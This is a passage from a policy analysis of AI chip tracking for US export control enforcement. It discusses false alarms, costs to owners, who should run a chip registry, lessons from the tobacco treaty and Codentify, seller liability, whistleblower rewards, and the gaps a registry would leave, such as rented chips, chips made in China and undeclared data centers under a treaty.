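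Asking owners for an explanation would help. Suppose honest owners can document the reason for 90% of their silent chips, for example with a repair order. That leaves 9,900 false alarms. If smugglers successfully invent explanations for half of the diverted chips, 25,000 true alarms remain. The share of true alarms rises to 72%, but officials have wrongly cleared 25,000 diverted chips. They should therefore visit a random sample of the owners whose explanations they accepted, since smugglers may use replicas to support a false story, as in the alleged Supermicro scheme.

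#### The cost to honest owners

False alarms also cost honest buyers money if Nvidia or BIS stops deliveries while investigating. At the September 2026 rental price of $3.28 an hour, a cloud company waiting a month for 1,000 H100s would lose about $2.4 million in rent, before subtracting electricity and other costs. That is more than twice what IAPS expects the tracking software to cost for all the chips in the world. A small cloud company might miss a loan payment because of a delay that a large one could absorb.

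Officials could limit this harm by letting deliveries continue until a chip has missed several checks and its owner has had time to respond. But a long grace period would let smugglers place more orders. The Supermicro-linked case suggests that smugglers can move huge orders within weeks, so a grace period of months would be too long.

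## Who should run chip tracking, and what could it not show?

The US government is probably best placed to run a registry of AI chips, as long as Nvidia and the server makers supply the data but don't control it. Companies that profit from a sale have little reason to look closely at what happens afterward, and an international body would take years to set up. Even a perfect registry would leave large gaps, because Chinese companies can rent American chips abroad, buy some legally, and use chips made in China.

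### Four possible record holders

| Who holds the records | Conflict of interest | Secrecy | Legal reach abroad | Capacity to act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each company | High: sellers check their own customers | Good: rivals see nothing | Whatever the sales contract allows | Can refuse further sales |
| An industry body | High if its members profit from the sales it polices | Members must trust a body they share with competitors | Its membership rules | Can suspend members, who may leave |
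| The US government | Moderate: it also promotes exports | Foreign buyers may fear American surveillance | Wide on paper, but inspectors need the host country's consent | Can fine companies and block sales, but has few inspectors |
| An international body | Low, though its members have their own aims | Rival governments could learn where chips are | Whatever its members agree to | Can usually only ask its members to act |

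Companies already hold the records, as they do in American drug tracing. This keeps customer lists private, but a company that investigates a suspicious customer may lose that customer. Nvidia can afford to lose customers while demand exceeds supply, but it will be more tempted to overlook problems if sales slow.

An industry body can work well when the offense costs its members money. Drugmakers pay for the EU's verification system, and fake medicines damage their sales and reputations. A chip manufacturer, by contrast, has already been paid for the chips that are diverted. ITSCI is a closer comparison. It depends on fees from the trade it polices, and some exporters it suspended went on to work with a competitor.

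Governments have conflicts of interest too. The US government wants other countries to use American chips, and it collects a 25% tariff on some that go to China. The agency that runs a registry may also have little say over how officials use it. According to its own press release, the Bureau of Industry and Security issued the November 2026 rule on remote access, but the Treasury and the National Security Council directed and wrote it.

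BIS has the strongest legal powers of the four, because it can make a license depend on good records and cut off a company that falsifies them. But it has little money to use these powers. Grunewald (2025), in *A Whistleblower Incentive Program to Enforce U.S. Export Controls*, put its budget at $191 million a year. Foreign governments could help. Malaysian officials, for example, can enter a Malaysian warehouse without negotiating with another country.

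A sensible compromise would be for BIS to hold a short record of each chip's identifiers, holder and approved site, while companies keep prices and contracts private. Friendly governments could look up the chips in their own territory and add their inspection results. They would have more reason to cooperate if the registry also helped them, for example by showing which local companies had bought chips under false pretenses.

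### The tobacco treaty and Codentify

Governments have already argued over whether an industry should track its own products. *Tobacco industry's elaborate attempts to control a global track and trace system* (Gilmore, Gallagher and Rowell, 2018) cites estimates that about a third of the world's cigarette exports ended up on the illicit market in the 1990s. Manufacturers could profit from this because distributors paid them whether or not the cigarettes were later smuggled. Smugglers also avoided taxes, so they could charge less and sell more.

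Countries responded with the WHO FCTC's *Protocol to Eliminate Illicit Trade in Tobacco Products*, a treaty adopted in 2012. Each member must control a tracking system for the tobacco products made in or imported into its territory. Each pack carries a unique code linked to records of where and when a factory made it, the first outside customer's invoice and payment, the intended market, and any known later buyers.

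The treaty forbids governments from delegating their tracking duties to the tobacco industry. Officials may deal with the industry only as far as strictly necessary, but they may make it pay for the system.

This rule put governments at odds with the tobacco industry over Codentify, a system that Philip Morris International developed and, in 2010, licensed for free to its three main competitors. Codentify generates a 12-character code from details such as the production line and time, and prints it on each pack. The companies promoted the system to governments, partly through an association they had set up in Zurich. In 2016 the association announced that it had sold Codentify to a company called Inexto, and Philip Morris said the system now met the EU's rules.

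Gilmore and colleagues argue that the sale didn't make Codentify independent, because Philip Morris kept some of the related intellectual property. They recommend that governments reject any system based on technology the industry has ever owned. Before the sale, *Assessment of the European Union's illicit trade agreements* had reported that Codentify didn't meet the treaty's requirement of government control.

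The evidence that Codentify failed to reduce smuggling is weaker. Gilmore and colleagues point out that the major manufacturers' own cigarettes still made up roughly 60% to 70% of the illicit market, although the industry said it used Codentify in over 100 countries. But that share might have been higher without Codentify. The figure also doesn't prove that manufacturers were involved, because smugglers can buy cigarettes legally in a low-tax country without a manufacturer's help.

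A more persuasive criticism is that Codentify started as a tool for telling genuine cigarettes from counterfeits. Counterfeits were only about 5% to 8% of the illicit market in most of the data, so even a perfect test would have missed most of the illicit trade. The designers of a chip registry could make the same mistake if they concentrated on proving that chips are genuine.

#### How far the rule fits chips

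Nvidia has an incentive similar to the tobacco companies', since it also gets paid before anyone diverts its products. That incentive is reason enough to keep Nvidia from deciding which customers pass screening, even though no public evidence ties it to smuggling in the way that court cases and internal documents tied the tobacco companies to it.

Chip tracking can't be fully independent of Nvidia, however. Any printer can put a code on a cigarette pack, but only Nvidia can easily give its GPUs the software and certificates they need to sign a reply. The government could still have those replies sent directly to its own servers and pay outside experts to test the software, so that Nvidia would supply the tool without controlling the results. Under Nvidia's current Fleet Intelligence software, Nvidia receives the data and decides what to do about it.

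#### The missing global link

The treaty also provided for a global focal point, an office through which one country could ask another about a suspicious pack. Each country would keep its own records instead of sending them to a central database, and would answer questions according to its own laws. Countries could ask only when they needed the information to detect or investigate illicit trade.

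The treaty entered into force in September 2018, according to *Impact of implementation of the WHO FCTC on the tobacco industry’s behaviour*, and set a deadline five years later. Its members missed the deadline, even though they had all agreed that cigarette smuggling was bad. In February 2024, a campaign group was still welcoming a proposal for an "interim solution" that would let countries exchange messages, according to GATC's *Tracking and Tracing Systems, including the global information-sharing focal point (Article 8)* (2024). The United States and China don't agree that chip smuggling is bad, so an international body would be a poor choice for enforcing American export controls.

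### Who pays when a customer's customer diverts chips?

Suppose Nvidia sells GPUs to a server maker, which builds them into servers for a company in Malaysia. That company sells the servers to a broker, who ships them to China. The broker has broken American law, and so has the Malaysian company if it knew the plan. It is less clear whether the server maker or Nvidia should pay anything.

At present, a chip seller may be legally safer not asking awkward questions. Grunewald explains that exporters face criminal penalties only for willful violations, and that BIS is reportedly reluctant to impose civil fines without evidence that a company knew about the violation. American export rules count deliberately avoiding the facts as knowledge, but that is hard to prove against a seller two steps removed from the violation. A seller that asks and ignores the answer therefore takes a legal risk.

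Lawmakers could instead make manufacturers pay for every diverted chip, even if they did nothing wrong. The EU tried something similar with cigarettes. In agreements that began in 2004, the four largest international companies promised to pay $1.9 billion in total, plus extra whenever authorities seized large quantities of their products. Gilmore and colleagues found that from 2006 to 2012, the extra payments covered just 0.08% of governments' estimated lost tax revenue.

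Payments for chips could be much larger. If officials found a quarter of diverted chips and the seller had to pay the full $34,000 price of an H100 for each one found, the seller would expect to lose $8,500 per diverted chip. The payment would have to be $136,000 for the expected loss to equal the price.

But large automatic payments would give companies a reason to make diverted chips harder to find. A server maker that owed $136,000 for every chip found might take down the serial-number page that journalists used to identify servers in China. Sellers might also turn away small foreign buyers, including honest ones, rather than risk having to pay.

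Requiring sellers to carry out specific checks would avoid most of these problems. The tobacco treaty requires companies to sell only quantities that match demand in the market where the buyer says it will sell them, and to report customers who break the rules. Sellers of AI chips could check a buyer's electricity supply. An eight-GPU H100 server draws up to about 10 kilowatts, so 1,000 of them need around 10 megawatts. A buyer with a 2-megawatt connection can't run them all and should have to explain where the rest are going.

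A seller would then be liable for skipping the check or ignoring the result, but not for being deceived by a good forgery. The fine has to be large enough to matter. British American Tobacco's £650,000 fine for oversupplying Belgium was later cut to £10,000. Lower fines for sellers that promptly report a diverted chip would also help, because BIS needs their sales records to trace it.

### Rewards for whistleblowers

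An employee who helped repack servers in unmarked boxes knows the registry is wrong. The Stop Stealing our Chips Act would pay such people to report what they know to BIS. Senators Mike Rounds, a Republican, and Mark Warner, a Democrat, introduced it in April 2025, according to the Office of Senator Warner (2026). The Senate passed it unanimously on May 20, 2026, and a House committee had approved a companion bill in April, according to NTD's *Senate Passes Legislation to Create Whistleblower Program* (2026). After the Senate vote, the bill still needed the full House's approval and the president's signature.

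Under the U.S. Senate's *Stop Stealing our Chips Act*, a whistleblower whose information leads to a fine could receive 10% to 30% of the money collected. Foreigners would qualify, but people on the main American sanctions lists would not. BIS would have 60 days to decide whether a report was credible, and would have to investigate if it was. An employee who lost their job for reporting could sue for reinstatement and twice their lost pay.

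The model is an SEC program that had paid whistleblowers more than $2.2 billion by mid-2025. The SEC also pays 10% to 30% of penalties, so Grunewald calculates that whistleblowers helped it win between $7 billion and $22 billion. The SEC might have won some of that without the tips, but many people were evidently willing to report their employers for a reward.

BIS can fine a company up to twice the value of an illegal sale. If a clerk at a Malaysian reseller reported the diversion of $100 million worth of servers, the maximum fine would be $200 million, and the reward would be between $20 million and $60 million if BIS collected all of it. If BIS could collect only $1 million from the reseller, the reward would be at most $300,000, and the clerk would get no reward if BIS couldn't collect anything. The clerk also couldn't expect much from the right to sue in an American court if the reseller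 did no business in the United States.

Grunewald considers this the most serious limitation, because many chip smugglers use small companies in places such as Singapore and Malaysia. He still expects the program to be useful, since some of the companies involved are large and have American operations. That seems right, though it means rewards would work better on employees of server makers and distributors than on employees of front companies. Congress could improve the program by letting BIS pay a fixed reward for information that leads to diverted chips, even if BIS can't collect a fine.

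The bill is more cautious about compliance staff, who generally can't claim a reward for information they learn through their job of finding violations. This stops them from saving up discoveries to sell to the government. They can claim a reward if they reasonably believe the company is obstructing an investigation, or if 120 days have passed since they told a supervisor or a senior compliance or legal officer. These exceptions matter because compliance staff raised concerns at Safe Chain and reportedly in the alleged Supermicro scheme, but a 120-day wait gives smugglers plenty of time to move servers.

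False reports are a manageable risk. Whistleblowers who want a reward have to submit their information under penalty of perjury, and BIS could ban people who repeatedly submit reports that aren't credible. A shortage of investigators is a more likely problem. The bill would pay for the program from fines, but these totaled only $13 million in the median year since 1996, adjusted for inflation, so BIS might have to wait for a big case before it could hire many people.

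### What a complete record would miss

Suppose every company reported honestly and BIS knew the owner and location of every American-designed AI chip. Officials could then find smuggled chips easily, but they would still know little about how much computing power Chinese companies can use.

#### Rented chips

For years, Chinese companies could legally rent GPUs abroad because BIS had advised in 2009 and 2014 that providing computing power over the internet was not an export, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

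The November 2026 rule narrows this exemption by controlling the chips instead of the rental. A company needs a license to export or transfer chips if it knows that a data center will use them to serve Chinese customers above the threshold of about 760 H100s. According to Morrison Foerster, data centers that were already doing this have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a license or "face future export restrictions". The firm considers some of BIS's claims about the legality of these older arrangements contestable.

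A registry of owners can't show whether a data center has crossed the threshold. Suppose a Chinese company rents 400 H100s at each of two sites in Malaysia. Neither site reaches the threshold alone, but the rule counts their chips together if the sites are linked and share work as a single system. Officials would need to know who the customer is, where its parent company is based, how many chips it rents and how the sites are connected, but the registry would list only the Malaysian owner of the 800 chips.

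Cloud companies could report large rentals, such as more than 100 H100s for over a week. Small rentals are too numerous and brief to be worth recording. As with sales, a front company in Singapore could rent the chips and let a Chinese company use them, and the cloud company would then unknowingly report the wrong user.

#### Chips sold legally or made in China

A registry would list as legal any chips that the United States allows China to buy, though these add to China's computing power just as much as smuggled ones do. The H200 has about the same processing speed as the H100. If Beijing let in the roughly 600,000 H200s that were waiting in Hong Kong, China would gain nearly as much computing power as Epoch AI thinks smugglers had supplied by the end of 2025.

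Buyers could also let others use their chips. The January 2026 rule in the Federal Register requires the recipient of a licensed chip to screen its customers and prevent unauthorized parties from using the chip remotely. The registry can show that the approved buyer still has the chip, but only the buyer's own records show whether it is meeting these requirements.

Most chips made in China would be missing from an American registry, because the US government can't make Chinese factories report their output. But some chips sold by Chinese companies come from abroad. TSMC reportedly made enough dies for Huawei to build over a million Ascend 910C processors, apparently in violation of American rules. Grunewald notes that TSMC reported this to the US government only after TechInsights, a research firm, examined a Huawei chip and found that TSMC seemed to have made it. A registry of TSMC's production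 would have listed the dies, but this would have been useful evidence only if officials had known who was really buying them.

#### What the chips are doing

An H100 can run a chatbot, help design a drug or help train a military system, and knowing who owns it and where it is doesn't reveal how it is being used. Inspectors could ask for customer contracts and records of large computing jobs, but an owner can describe a job falsely, and customers have good reasons to keep their data and models private.

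Researchers have proposed having chips save occasional snapshots of the model they are training, so that an inspector could later check whether the snapshots match the owner's account of the training. Inspectors would still need a registry to know whether they had snapshots from all the chips. They could use the registry to find out which owners to ask, but they would still have to ask those owners what they had trained.

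### Why a 97% complete record may not be enough

Epoch AI's median estimate is that smuggled chips make up about 3% of the world's AI computing power but a third of China's. If so, the 660,000 H100-equivalents that smugglers supplied imply totals of about 22 million worldwide and about 2 million in China.

Suppose a record covers 97% of the world's AI computing power. How useful it is for judging China's computing power depends on which 3% is missing.

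| What is missing from the record | Share of world total recorded | Missing from China's total | Share of China's total missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% of the chips in every country | 97% | About 60,000 H100-equivalents | 3% |
| Only the smuggled chips | 97% | 660,000 | 33% |
| The smuggled chips and an equal amount of Chinese-made computing power | 94% | 1.32 million | 67% |

In the second row, officials would think China had 1.32 million H100-equivalents when it had 1.98 million, 50% more. The third row uses an invented figure for Chinese-made chips, but it illustrates how a record can look nearly complete while leaving out most of the computing power in the country officials care about most.

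The missing chips' share of China's total varies widely across the range of Epoch AI's smuggling estimate. If smugglers had supplied only 290,000 H100-equivalents and everything else stayed the same, the share would be about 18%. At the upper estimate of 1.6 million, it would be 55%.

A registry based on factory records would probably list the smuggled chips, but in the wrong place. It could include every chip and still show 660,000 H100-equivalents in Malaysia or Singapore that were actually in China. Officials should therefore report how many entries someone has recently confirmed, broken down by country and type of owner. A worldwide confirmation rate of 97% would be much less reassuring if the rate were 99.9% for the large American cloud companies and 60% for new companies in Southeast Asia.

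Investigators can also test the registry against chips found in China. Suppose police or journalists find 1,000 of them. If the registry had already listed 900 as missing, its checks are working. If it had listed 900 as recently confirmed in Malaysia, someone is defeating the checks, and other confirmations from those sites are also suspect. The chips found may not be typical, but this comparison is still better evidence of whether the registry works than its number of entries.

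### Finding undeclared data centers under a treaty

Governments might one day agree to limit the training of very powerful AI models. Each would then want to know whether the others were hiding data centers. Inspectors could count the chips at every site a country declared, but that would tell them nothing about the sites it didn't declare. To look for those, they would have to start with the number of chips that factories had made:

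undeclared chips = chips produced − chips destroyed − chips counted at declared sites

Suppose factories have produced 22 million H100-equivalents, recyclers have destroyed 500,000, and inspectors have counted 21.2 million. The other 300,000 are missing. According to Grunewald, xAI trained its Grok 3 model in early 2025 on a cluster that then had about 100,000 H100s. The missing chips could fill three clusters of that size.

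The count would need to be very accurate. A cluster of 100,000 H100s is less than half a percent of the total in this example. If the production figure could be wrong by 1% in either direction, the error could reach 220,000 H100-equivalents, enough to hide two such clusters or to make a country that had hidden nothing appear to be hiding chips. Inspectors would also have to reconstruct production from before the treaty and estimate how many old chips had been scrapped without a record.

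Export enforcement can work with a much less accurate count than a treaty can. If BIS learns of one missing server, it can question the last owner and perhaps uncover a smuggling network, even if it doesn't know how many chips exist worldwide. Finding half the diverted chips would be a great success for BIS, but under a treaty, the chips still hidden could be enough for a country to break the agreement.

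A treaty would also need the consent of the countries it was meant to restrain. The United States can put conditions on sales of American chips without asking China. But a worldwide production count would require China, Taiwan and the United States to let inspectors into their chip factories. All sides would have to declare sites they now keep secret, including military ones. Governments could search satellite images and electricity data for signs of large data centers without needing permission, but this wouldn't show how many chips were inside.

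Chip tracking could be modeled on nuclear inspections. Countries keep their own accounts of nuclear material and report them to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which sends inspectors to check. A similar body for chips could compare national registries without putting every customer's details in a public database. Its inspectors would be at a disadvantage, though, because hidden chips emit no radiation for them to detect.

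Using one registry for both export enforcement and treaty verification could cause a conflict. China would be reluctant to declare smuggled chips to treaty inspectors if the United States could use the declaration to prosecute the people who supplied them. But if China left those chips out, the count would be too low. The United States might therefore have to promise not to use treaty declarations in export cases, and let China keep the smuggled chips.
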